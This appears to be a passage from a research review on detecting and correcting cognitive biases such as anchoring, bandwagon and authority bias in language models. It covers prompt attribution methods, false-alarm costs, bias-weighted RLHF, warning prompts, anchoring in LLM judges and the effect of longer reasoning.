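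Some of the gap may arise because the models received only one-line definitions, whereas the annotators worked from a full codebook, and because Fettach and De Bie did not request any reasoning mode. A more basic limitation for correcting model decisions is that the labels describe likely effects on human readers. A passage that would sway a reader may not change a model's answer, which may instead shift in response to something readers would ignore, such as a dice roll.

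The poor results on location matter most for correction, because detecting an appeal to authority in a prompt does not identify the sentence to remove. SACD, a prompt-rewriting method, addresses this by checking one sentence at a time.

In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026) tested bias detection on prompts written for models. They made three biased versions of each of 937 yes/no questions by adding a sentence in favour of the wrong answer. In the acquiescence version, which tests the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, the user says "I think the answer is X" and asks for the model's view. The availability version attributes the wrong answer to a recent news article, and the bandwagon version attributes it to everyone else. The detectors were QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and each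 could draw on retrieved encyclopedia passages about cognitive biases.

QwQ was the best at naming the bias, with an F1 of 1.00 for bandwagon, 0.91 for availability and 0.12 for acquiescence. It labelled many of the acquiescence prompts as unbiased, possibly because a user's opinion looks like normal conversation. Yet acquiescence had reduced accuracy the most when the researchers gave the same prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, in mid-2025. Every bandwagon prompt used the same sentence, so QwQ only had to recognise one phrase to get a perfect score.

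### Asking a model to inspect its own question

A model can also check a question for a biasing cue and respond to it in the same output. It then either answers or, if the prompt allows it, declines to choose.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two inspection prompts on 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. The general prompt asked the model to define cognitive bias and identify any instances in the decision-making process. The specific prompt asked the same about one named bias, such as the base rate fallacy (ignoring how common something is). Each prompt had one version that forced a choice and another that added a "not sure" option. The models tested were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all old by late 2026.

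Since a model that may abstain can avoid errors by answering less often, one score is not enough. Zhong and colleagues define three:

decisiveness rate = questions answered ÷ all questions

error rate = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

accuracy on answered items = correct answers ÷ questions answered

With these definitions, the error rate and the accuracy must add up to 100%. The reported figures do not, because the error rates divide wrong answers by all 205 questions, as the detailed counts in the appendix of *Balancing Rigor and Utility* show. The table uses those counts for GPT-4. Every column except the last gives shares of all questions.

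| Inspection | May abstain | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 33.2% | 66.8% | – | 33.2% |
| General | No | 68.3% | 31.7% | – | 68.3% |
| Specific | No | 79.0% | 21.0% | – | 79.0% |
| None | Yes | 36.1% | 38.5% | 25.4% | 48.4% |
| General | Yes | 30.2% | 10.7% | 59.0% | 73.8% |
| Specific | Yes | 56.1% | 3.9% | 40.0% | 93.5% |

The paper's best result is the 93.5% in the last row, but GPT-4 reached it by declining 40% of the questions. Compared with the version of the prompt that forced a choice, the option to abstain reduced wrong answers by 17.1 percentage points and correct answers by 22.9. If an abstention counts as zero, allowing it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.34 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true of a medical diagnosis but not of a film recommendation. Under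 general inspection the figure is 1.81, because GPT-4 declined 59% of the questions.

The wording of the options also affected answers in ways unrelated to abstaining. On 30 questions about sample size, GPT-4 without inspection answered 20% correctly when forced to choose and 93% when it could abstain, although it abstained only once. Differences between rows of the table are therefore partly due to the prompt's wording.

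Inspection did not help GPT-4 or Gemini with anchoring when they had to choose an answer. Both answered 80% of the 20 anchoring questions correctly without inspection and 80% with the specific prompt. The general prompt lowered the scores to 70% for GPT-4, 65% for Gemini and from 25% to 15% for Llama 3 70B, but each drop amounts to only two or three answers. The specific prompt raised Llama's score to 65%. However, 15 of the 20 questions require the model to analyse someone else's behaviour. In the published example, the model has to choose which psychological effect explains shoppers' habits, and "anchoring bias" is one of the options. A prompt that names anchoring may give away the answer. These questions also test whether a model can recognise anchoring in other people, which is different from resisting an anchor in its own prompt.

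Specific inspection also requires someone to know already which bias to name. Zhong and colleagues propose a loop in which GPT-4o names the most likely bias if the model abstains, and the model answers again with that name in the prompt. GPT-4o named the exact bias in 65.9% of the questions and a synonym or broader category in another 14.6%. It was right in 65% of cases for anchoring and 46% for the regression fallacy (finding a cause for what is only a return to normal).

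These figures measure how well GPT-4o names a trap when one is present, but they don't measure false positives. Every question in the set targets a bias, and the detection prompt asks which trap the question contains, not whether it contains one. A detector that reported a trap in every question, even unbiased ones, would do equally well. The loop begins only when the model abstains, so it cannot help with a confident wrong answer.

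### Removing parts of the prompt

Both of these methods rely on a model's assessment of a text. A more direct approach is to divide the prompt into parts, run the model without some of them, and attribute changes in the output to the missing parts. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, removes a single part in each run.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses such removals to check whether a model can tell which part of a prompt most affects its own answer. In one example about workers solving a puzzle, the model answered 1 in all five runs with the full prompt. Removing the request to convert units changed all five answers, four of them to 60, while removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one.

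Without the facts of the problem, the model had nothing to calculate and defaulted to small numbers, which often happened to match its original answer, so this result doesn't show that the facts hardly matter. Removing a necessary part changes the question, and the new answer can no longer serve as a control for the old one. Leave-one-out works best for parts that the question doesn't need, such as a dice roll or an earlier score.

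Removing parts of a prompt one at a time can miss a biasing cue that appears twice. Suppose a model grades an essay, and the prompt also contains a scoring guide, a header giving an earlier score of 4, and a reviewer's comment repeating that score. The model gives the essay a 6. Removing only the header or only the comment doesn't change the grade, because the earlier score still appears in the other, so each part seems harmless. Removing both raises the grade to 8.

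Banzhaf values, which the lawyer John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to analyse weighted voting, avoid this problem by testing each part in every combination of the others:

Banzhaf value of a part = average of (output with the part − output without it) over all combinations of the other parts

The table shows the calculation for the header. The essay itself is always in the prompt.

| Other parts present | Grade without header | Grade with header | Difference |
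|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Comment | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Scoring guide | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Comment and scoring guide | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The average difference is −1, so the header's Banzhaf value is −1. The same calculation gives −1 for the comment and +1 for the scoring guide. Shapley values, a better-known alternative, are also averages over combinations, but they weight each combination according to how many parts it contains.

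Leave-one-out needs one run per part plus one for the full prompt, while Banzhaf values need a run for every combination of parts, or 16 runs for four parts and more than a million for twenty. In tests on selecting useful passages for a model, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when runs are limited, but less accurate than Shapley values. Even one run per part takes a lot of compute for a long prompt, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out values at once.

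*Anchors in the Machine* used exact Banzhaf values to study anchoring in six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. Each prompt had four parts: a scene such as a spinning wheel, a question asking whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the anchor, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The output was the log probability the model gave each answer from 0% to 100%. The paper averaged the anchor's Banzhaf value over these 101 answers and expressed the difference between the high and low anchors as a multiplier, with values above 1 meaning that the high anchor contributed more.

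The size of the multiplier often did not match the size of the shift in the estimate. On a question about European Union members with anchors of 30 and 85, Llama-2-7B's expected answer rose by 53 points, almost the full distance between the anchors, but the multiplier was only 0.65. On a question about South American countries with anchors of 10 and 65, Phi-2's expected answer rose by only 1.5 points, while the multiplier was 2.93. GPT-Neo-125M's estimates moved towards the anchor in all ten tests outside the classic African question, yet its multiplier was below 1 in eight of them.

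The choice of output is probably part of the explanation. An anchor of 85 can make answers near 85 much more likely and all the others less likely. An average that gives equal weight to all 101 answers, most of which the model would almost never give, mixes these changes together. It shows whether the anchor made percentages more likely in general, not which percentage it favoured. Using the expected answer as the output, as in the grading example, would measure anchoring more directly. The removals also produced odd prompts, since without the anchor the question ends in "higher or lower than?". A low contribution from the anchor's field therefore does not rule out strong anchoring, and comparing the model's answers under a high and a low anchor remains the better test.

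### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts contain a biasing cue, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 45 biased prompts and 95 clean ones, so only 32% of its flags are right, even though the detector sounds accurate.

Whether to correct every flagged decision depends on what the correction does in each group. It pays if

45 × average gain on a biased decision > 95 × average harm to a clean decision

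so the average harm must be less than 45 ÷ 95, or 47%, of the average gain. If a correction brings biased grades one point closer to the control answer, it must move clean grades less than 0.47 points away from it on average. The table shows how this limit depends on the detector and on how common the cue is.

| Biased prompts per 1,000 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Biased prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged | Largest acceptable harm, as a share of the gain |
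|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 47% |
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 474% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 9% |
| 500 | 90% | 10% | 450 | 50 | 900% |

When cues are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few biased prompts. In the first row, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% would raise the limit only from 47% to 53%. The last row shows why a correction can look much safer on a test set where half the prompts contain a cue than it would be in ordinary use. Three quarters of the prompts that Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues used contained a cue.

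The news results suggest that real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. For authority triggers, the models in Fettach and De Bie's tests flagged about 30 articles when 19 should have been flagged, with an average F1 of 0.55. That implies roughly 13 or 14 hits, a hit rate of about 71% and a false-alarm rate of about 53%. With 50 biased prompts in 1,000, such a detector would flag about 35 of them and 500 clean ones. Correcting every flagged prompt would then help overall only if the average harm to a clean prompt were below 7% of the average gain on a biased one.

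Published tests often don't measure the harm caused by false alarms. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues followed their detection experiment with warnings based on what QwQ had detected, and average accuracy improved. But they added the warnings only to prompts that contained a cue, so they couldn't estimate how much harm a false alarm would do.

A detector that uses little compute can flag suspicious passages first, so that only the flagged prompts need to be run with and without the passage. If it flags 140 of 1,000 prompts, checking them with ten answers per version takes 2,800 calls, compared with 20,000 for checking all 1,000. This check rules out flagged details that had no effect on the answer and so need no correction, but it does not rule out informative details, such as a house's listing price, because removing those changes the answer too.

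### Correcting in proportion to the evidence

If a detector reports a probability, a decision can be partly corrected. Suppose a model gives a grade of 5, a full correction would raise it to 7, and the correction has a 32% chance of being appropriate, as for the flags above. Moving the grade 32% of the way, to 5.64, minimizes the expected squared error. When the evidence is weak, the adjustment is small, but if the bias is real, most of its effect remains.

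Horter, Markham and colleagues (May 2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a similar idea to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. The main model then trains to earn high scores. If people's preferences are biased, the reward model learns the bias too. The usual formula for a person's choice is

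probability of preferring A to B = logistic(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The parameter β stands for how reliably people choose the response with the higher reward. Developers usually give it one fixed value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it separately for each preference label:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

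D is an LLM judge's estimate of the probability that the label reflects a cognitive bias. As D rises, β falls, and a label with a small β has little influence on the reward model. θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so β fell smoothly but steeply, from 0.95 at D = 0.30 to 0.05 at D = 0.50.

That experiment had no human participants and used 29,000 test cases from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, each reduced to a choice between the least and the most biased option. For each training question, the researchers generated three labels that preferred the biased option and one that preferred the unbiased option. They trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 on these labels and measured how often it chose the unbiased option on new questions. Before this training, the model did so 42.4% of the time. Training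 with a fixed β reduced the rate to about 1.8%, because the model learned the bias in the majority of labels. Training with the variable β raised it to 67.6%. Fixed values as low as 0.1 were no better than 1.0, so the benefit came from treating labels differently rather than from trusting all of them less.

The advantage held when the proportion of biased labels changed. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, the model chose the unbiased option 82.7% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a fixed β. With five biased labels for each unbiased one, the figures were 53.5% and 1.8%. Training raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the range of chance.

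A second experiment used the 205 questions of Zhong and colleagues, with only 21 in the test set. Training with the variable β led to 49.2% unbiased choices, far more than the 9% to 10% with a fixed β, but about the same as random guessing between two options. Horter and colleagues also tested this model on 100 anchoring questions from the larger benchmark. It chose the unbiased option 44.3% of the time, up from 37.7% for the untrained model. They present this as evidence that the training carries over to new material, but the score is still below 50%.

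The second experiment also compared detecting bias from the question with detecting it from the response. Some questions invite a bias, but a careful person still answers them correctly, and those labels are especially useful for training. A detector that checks only the question would discount these correct answers along with the biased ones, so the method also scores the chosen response. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on whether the question invited a bias, 9.4% of choices were unbiased, no better than with a fixed β. When β depended only on the response, 54.6% of choices were unbiased.

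The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the larger experiment, the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, identified the more biased of two responses 82.2% of the time after an adjustment based on 20 labelled examples per bias. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85% of the time, training with the variable β gave over 80 percentage points more unbiased choices than training with a fixed β. For the four biases on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

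## Warning the model about the cue

The simplest correction is an extra sentence in the prompt. It requires no access to the model's internal activity and adds little to the cost of a call. But the cue stays in the prompt, so the correction works only if the model can discount it when asked. There are four main kinds of warning.

| Correction | Sample wording | When the model reads it | What the user must know |
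|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the bias | "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." | Before answering | Which bias is likely |
| Disregarding the cue | "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." | Before answering | What the cue is |
| Arguing the opposite | "List reasons why the true figure could be far below 400, then answer." | Before or after answering | Which way the cue pulls |
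| Asking afterwards | "Could you be wrong?" | After answering | Nothing |

The sentence about order bias comes from Sumita and colleagues, and the one about prior scores comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The question "Could you be wrong?" comes from Hills's *Could you be wrong* (2025). The sample for arguing the opposite is an illustration for a prompt with a high anchor of 400.

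Psychologists call arguing the opposite "considering the opposite", a correction that follows from the selective accessibility account of anchoring. Hills recounts an experiment in which people answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong, and then answered again. Combining the two answers improved on the first by about ten times as much as it did when people simply answered twice. Copying the method for a model therefore means combining its two answers rather than keeping only the second.

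A good argument for the wrong answer may be too persuasive to a language model. *Who Flips?* (2026) tests whether models keep correct answers when shown plausible arguments against them, including arguments the models had to write themselves. Models gave up their answers more readily on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. Asking a model to argue the opposite could therefore lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, especially on questions where it cannot check its answer by calculation.

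### Two early tests with different results

In 2024, Sumita and colleagues tested the effect of naming the bias when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged pairs of texts. Naming the bias worked best against the bandwagon effect. The share of pairs in which the model sided with the stated majority both times fell from 52% to 26% for GPT-3.5 and from 21% to 14% for GPT-4. Random choice would also produce a share of about 26%, so the GPT-3.5 result alone does not show that the model had begun to judge the texts on their merits.

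Naming other biases had much less effect. It hardly changed either model's tendency to choose a text because of its position, and GPT-3.5's preference for longer texts grew slightly. Sumita and colleagues also asked the models to answer as most people would, which raised GPT-3.5's bandwagon figure to 96%, as one might expect from an instruction to follow the majority. Anchoring was not among the six biases they tested.

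Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested anchoring and found that warnings failed. They used questions from an online forecasting game. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa on the day of a beer festival and gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. The anchored versions added another person's forecast, either 60°F or 76°F. Lou and Sun tried four corrections with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 12 questions with forecasts of this kind, collecting 30 answers to each version. One prompt told the model that the hints contained an expert's answer and added "please ignore it when you are answering the question". The others asked the model to reason step by step, to begin with general principles, or to review its answer.

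The answers still followed the forecasts under all four prompts. Dividing the published gap between answers by the gap between forecasts gives a rough anchoring index for each question. With the instruction to ignore the forecast, the average index rose from 0.88 to 0.89 for GPT-4 and from 0.78 to 0.88 for GPT-4o. The instruction may have backfired on GPT-4o by describing the forecaster as an expert. The prompt also asked the model to explain its principles, so it did not test the word "ignore" in isolation.

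Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 the high and the low forecast together. On 8 of the 12 questions, the forecasts lay on either side of the control answer, and GPT-4's average answer was very close to it. In one case it was 68.53, compared with 68 without any forecast. On the other four questions, the average was still far off, in one case 22 instead of 16. The two anchors may have cancelled each other out. To use this method on a real decision, someone would have to supply a second number on the correct side of the control answer without knowing that answer.

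The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether a model can discount a cue on request, but the cues were different. A model judging two texts can ignore the sentence about the majority because the texts contain all the information it needs, but a model guessing next Sunday's temperature has only two relevant numbers and would lose one by ignoring the forecast. Both studies tested GPT-4, so a difference between model generations is not the obvious explanation.

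The type of bias does not reliably predict whether a warning will work, either. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts against several groups of biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They report that the prompts made answers to opinion questions 40.5% less dependent on the order of the options, whereas Sumita and colleagues had found almost no effect on order. For judgement biases, which include anchoring, accuracy, measured as agreement with the control answer, fell by 4.4%, so the prompts moved some decisions further from where they would have been without the cue.

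General advice to be careful is no more dependable. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports that two small models showed slightly more anchoring when told to "think carefully and cautiously". The share of questions with clear anchoring rose from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Drawing attention to the anchor might work better than asking the model to ignore it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced average anchoring on all five questions, but the reduction was not statistically reliable, and anchoring increased for DeepSeek-V3.

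### Asking whether the answer could be wrong

Asking a question after the model answers has a practical advantage because the user does not need to know which bias to look for. Hills argues that a model's training data contains plenty of counterevidence and criticism that a normal question does not bring out. In July 2025, Hills asked ChatGPT-4o "Could you be wrong?" after its answers to three prompts.

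Hills first asked ChatGPT to match words with the names Sara and John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John, then acknowledged the stereotype when Hills asked the follow-up question. Next, Hills asked which of four scenarios, each describing a person's background and genes, would make a disorder of an invented organ most common. ChatGPT picked one, and mentioned that the disorder appeared to be fictional only after the follow-up. The third question was about the claim that too many options make people choose badly. ChatGPT first presented the supporting evidence, then mentioned failed replications after the follow-up. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results.

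These examples show that the question can bring out relevant knowledge missing from the first answer, but not that it reduces bias. Hills did not measure any decision before and after the question, and none of the examples involved an anchor or a sound first answer. ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" in all three published examples, and if a model always admits possible error, its admissions do not help distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes how a similar question, "Are you sure?", can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

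Expressions of doubt often come with an instruction to check the work, which makes it hard to tell which part helped. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) tested the two separately on 6,400 tasks with exact answers, using six open models with up to 8 billion parameters and placing the wording before the answer. When the prompt did not ask for visible reasoning, self-doubt alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, and an instruction to check raised it by 15.0. Adding self-doubt to the instruction to check added only 0.6 points more. Across the six models, the average effect of adding self-doubt ranged from −1.43 to +2.59 points. The tasks did not measure cognitive biases, but the result is a reason to try a plain instruction to check before anything more elaborate.

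Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable evidence for both kinds of prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges on seven biases, with 500 items for each. In one condition, the prompt described the bias before the model judged the answers. In another, the model gave a verdict, examined it for a particular bias, then judged again. This self-critique improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. Describing the bias beforehand improved 13, left one unchanged and worsened seven.

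A warning that named the bias worked better than self-critique against authority bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it cites a prestigious source. Claude's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% with the warning and to 84.4% with self-critique. Of Claude's 106 original mistakes, the warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. In a typical failed self-critique, Claude recognised that a citation was fabricated but still found no bias, reasoning that the judge might have chosen the answer for its relevance.

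However, the design of the authority test favours the warning. The researchers added fabricated citations only to wrong answers and rewrote the correct answers in a plainer or more hesitant style. They warned the judge that citations do not make an answer correct and that an unsure tone does not make it wrong. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would do very well on these items but badly on real ones, where a citation is often a good sign. The test could not reveal this kind of false correction because it had no items without the cue and none with genuine supporting citations. Anchoring was not among the seven biases.

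Guided self-revision gives the model a fixed procedure instead of an open question. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) had models revise their own responses using methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice. In one method, the model checks whether a response relies on a stereotype, considers why the stereotype may be inaccurate, and replaces it with a neutral or evidence-based statement. Revision with prior training on worked examples and revision without it had the two best average rankings on each of three models. The work concerns social stereotypes, so it is not known whether a similar procedure would help with an irrelevant number.

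### A low earlier score shown to an LLM judge

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026) reports the most detailed test of a warning against an anchor. It covers a common setup in which one model writes a text, a judge scores it, and the writer revises it until the score is high enough. If the software keeps the old score in the prompt, the judge sees it when grading the new version.

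The researchers used 20 texts, five each for summarising, reviewing code, creative writing and answering factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 meant acceptance. There were three conditions:

- The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt also described the text as a revision.
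- The full prompt added an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

The text was identical in all three conditions, so the earlier score carried no information about the text's quality. Eight models scored every text 100 times in each condition at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 calls, about 185,000 produced a usable score. The table compares the full prompt with the plain one.

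| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
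| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Ratings fell reliably in seven of the eight models, although the drop was tiny for Llama-3.3-70B. The average drop was 0.05 points for code reviews and between 0.28 and 0.34 for the other three types of text. Among the combinations of model and text with control scores between 3 and 4.5, the average drop was 0.227, which suggests that ratings fell not only because most control scores were high and had more room to fall than to rise.

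It is less clear that the judges were moving towards the number itself. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative text, the average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with the full one. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. The judge may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text was flawed. Since every earlier score was below the acceptance threshold, the experiment cannot show whether a high score would have raised the ratings.

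### A warning that raised both scores

The researchers then tested two corrections with GPT-4.1 on one text, a summary about relativity. One was a warning to score the text only by the scoring guide and to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and information about revisions. The other was an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step before giving a score. With each prompt, GPT-4.1 scored the text 100 times without an earlier score and 100 times with each of four earlier scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9). The last column of the table shows how much the new score rose for each extra point in the earlier score.

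| Prompt | No earlier score | Low earlier score | Gap | Rise per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | 0.429 | 0.267 |
| With warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | 0.457 | −0.007 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | 0.633 | 0.506 |

The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores but did not reduce the influence of the earlier score. When the prompt included an earlier score, the warning raised the average from 3.817 to 4.043, enough to cross the acceptance threshold. But it also raised the average without an earlier score, from 4.245 to 4.500. With the warning in both prompts, the gap was 0.457, slightly larger than before. Comparing 4.043 with the original control score of 4.245 would give a gap of just 0.202 and wrongly suggest that the warning had removed more than half the bias.

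The increase in the gap from 0.429 to 0.457 is small and could be due to chance, since the intervals around the two gaps overlap. It is safest to conclude only that the warning did not help on this text. Step-by-step analysis clearly made the gap larger. It also used 17.7% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), compared with 6.2% more for the warning.

Comparing high and low anchors would have been even more misleading. With the original prompt, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.267, equivalent to an anchoring index of about 0.27. The warning reduced this effect to almost exactly 0, so by that measure it fully succeeded. But it removed only the influence of the earlier score's size. The presence of a low earlier score, along with the other details about the revision, still lowered the new score by nearly half a point.

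If the relationship is roughly linear, the warning reduced the effect of some anchors and increased the effect of others. It would have cut the gap from about 0.82 to 0.45 for an earlier score of 1.0, but increased it from about 0.05 to 0.47 for an earlier score of 3.9, which originally had almost no effect. An average over the four anchors doesn't show this difference.

### The same warning on compliance messages

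The warning did better in a test with real data. A company's compliance system, originally using Llama-3-8B, had classified 441 marketing campaign messages as compliant, drifting from the rules, or prohibited. People had also labelled every message, and judged by their labels, Llama-3-8B had been right on 219 and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then classified all 441 messages again.

For the 219 messages that the first classifier labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label and presented it as the earlier result.

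| Prompt | Accuracy with no earlier label | Accuracy with a false label | Change (percentage points) | Correct answers that switched to the false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.26% | 68.49% | −7.76 | 17 of 167 |
| With warning | 74.43% | 74.43% | 0.00 | 7 of 163 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 68.04% | 62.56% | −5.48 | 20 of 149 |

The warning cut the accuracy loss from 7.76 points to zero. With it, GPT-4.1 got 13 more messages right when shown a false label and four fewer right when shown no label, so this time the gain did not come from a higher control score. Seven correct answers still switched to the false label, but improvements on other messages offset them. With only 219 messages, the false label's true effect on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6.

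The warning only partly worked on the 222 messages that the first classifier got wrong. Seeing the classifier's actual wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 21.6% to 11.3% with the original prompt, and from 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning. The warning raised accuracy both with and without the label, but it only narrowed the gap between them from 10.4 points to 7.2.

There are several possible reasons why the warning removed the loss on one set of messages but not the gap in scores on the summary. A classifier has to choose one of three classes, so a slight pull often leaves its choice unchanged, but the same pull shows up in a score with decimals. A false label is also a specific answer, which GPT-4.1 could reject by checking the message against the rules. A failing score suggests that something is wrong with the text without identifying the fault, so there is less to check. The summary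 result may also be peculiar to that text, since the 1,500 calls were about a single summary. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and the researchers conclude that a warning needs testing on the particular model and task.

They prefer to leave the earlier score out when the workflow allows it. This is more dependable than a warning because a score that isn't in the prompt cannot influence the judge. It is also easy in this setting because the software inserts the score, so no one has to search the prompt for a cue. Leaving it out shortens the prompt too.

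The main argument for keeping the score is that earlier judgements can contain useful information. The paper cites research in which human raters were more consistent when they saw earlier scores, if individual ratings were noisy. Its own experiments could not show this benefit because the earlier scores were random and the earlier labels were always wrong. If a judge needs to know whether a revision fixed earlier faults, a reasonable compromise would be to give it a description of those faults without the score.

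## Longer reasoning and several estimates

Two further corrections are to have the model write a longer chain-of-thought before it answers, or make several estimates instead of one. Both follow advice that psychologists have given to people. The user does not need to know which cue is present, and the cue stays in the prompt.

### The prediction from dual-process psychology

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, associative judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. They attribute biases such as anchoring to fast judgement, which deliberate reasoning can check and override. Reasoning models seem to have a counterpart to deliberation, because developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering. Users can often cap its length or choose a level of effort. If the analogy holds, bias should shrink as the reasoning gets longer.

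There were already reasons to doubt that longer reasoning reduces anchoring. In experiments by Röseler and colleagues, hurrying people did not increase their anchoring. Lou and Sun found no benefit from asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, and a similar instruction widened the gap when GPT-4.1 graded a summary. But a model following a one-line instruction to reason may do so much less than a model trained to reason.

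In October 2026, Obada Kraishan tested the prediction on reasoning models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Kraishan used 30 management scenarios from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

Kraishan compared reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-thinking always reason, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which may also differ from them in other ways. This made seven models, counting the two versions of Claude separately. Each model answered every question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. The reasoning models did so with limits of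 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens.

The requested ceiling was a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens they used.

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

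Claude stayed within the ceiling but never came close to the higher ones. GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, and the service relaying the requests converted all three positive ceilings to effectively the same level. The ceiling did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-thinking, which exceeded 1,024 tokens in 79% and 52% of calls at that setting. Kraishan therefore excluded these two models' answers at a ceiling of 0 and related bias to the tokens each model actually used. An analysis based on the requested ceilings would have treated GPT-5.1's single effort level as three different amounts of reasoning.

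### No reliable reduction in bias

The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. The average size of GPT-5.1's shifts was 0.299 of the answer scale with reasoning and 0.243 without, and the other three comparisons showed smaller differences in the same direction. Across all four, the reasoning models' shifts were larger by 0.031 on average (p = .157). If reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so the result does not show that reasoning increases bias. But a large benefit is unlikely on these questions, because the 95% interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, and its lower end is a reduction of only one hundredth of the scale.

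Using more tokens did not reliably help either. The size of Claude's shifts barely changed as its reasoning ranged from nothing to about 800 tokens, the cleanest test among these models. GPT-5.1's shifts grew slightly in one of two analyses, though the comparison is mostly between some reasoning and none. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-thinking showed no reliable trend. The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 were already negative on average and became slightly more negative as the models reasoned more, so extra reasoning took these two models further from the human pattern without bringing them closer to their control answers.

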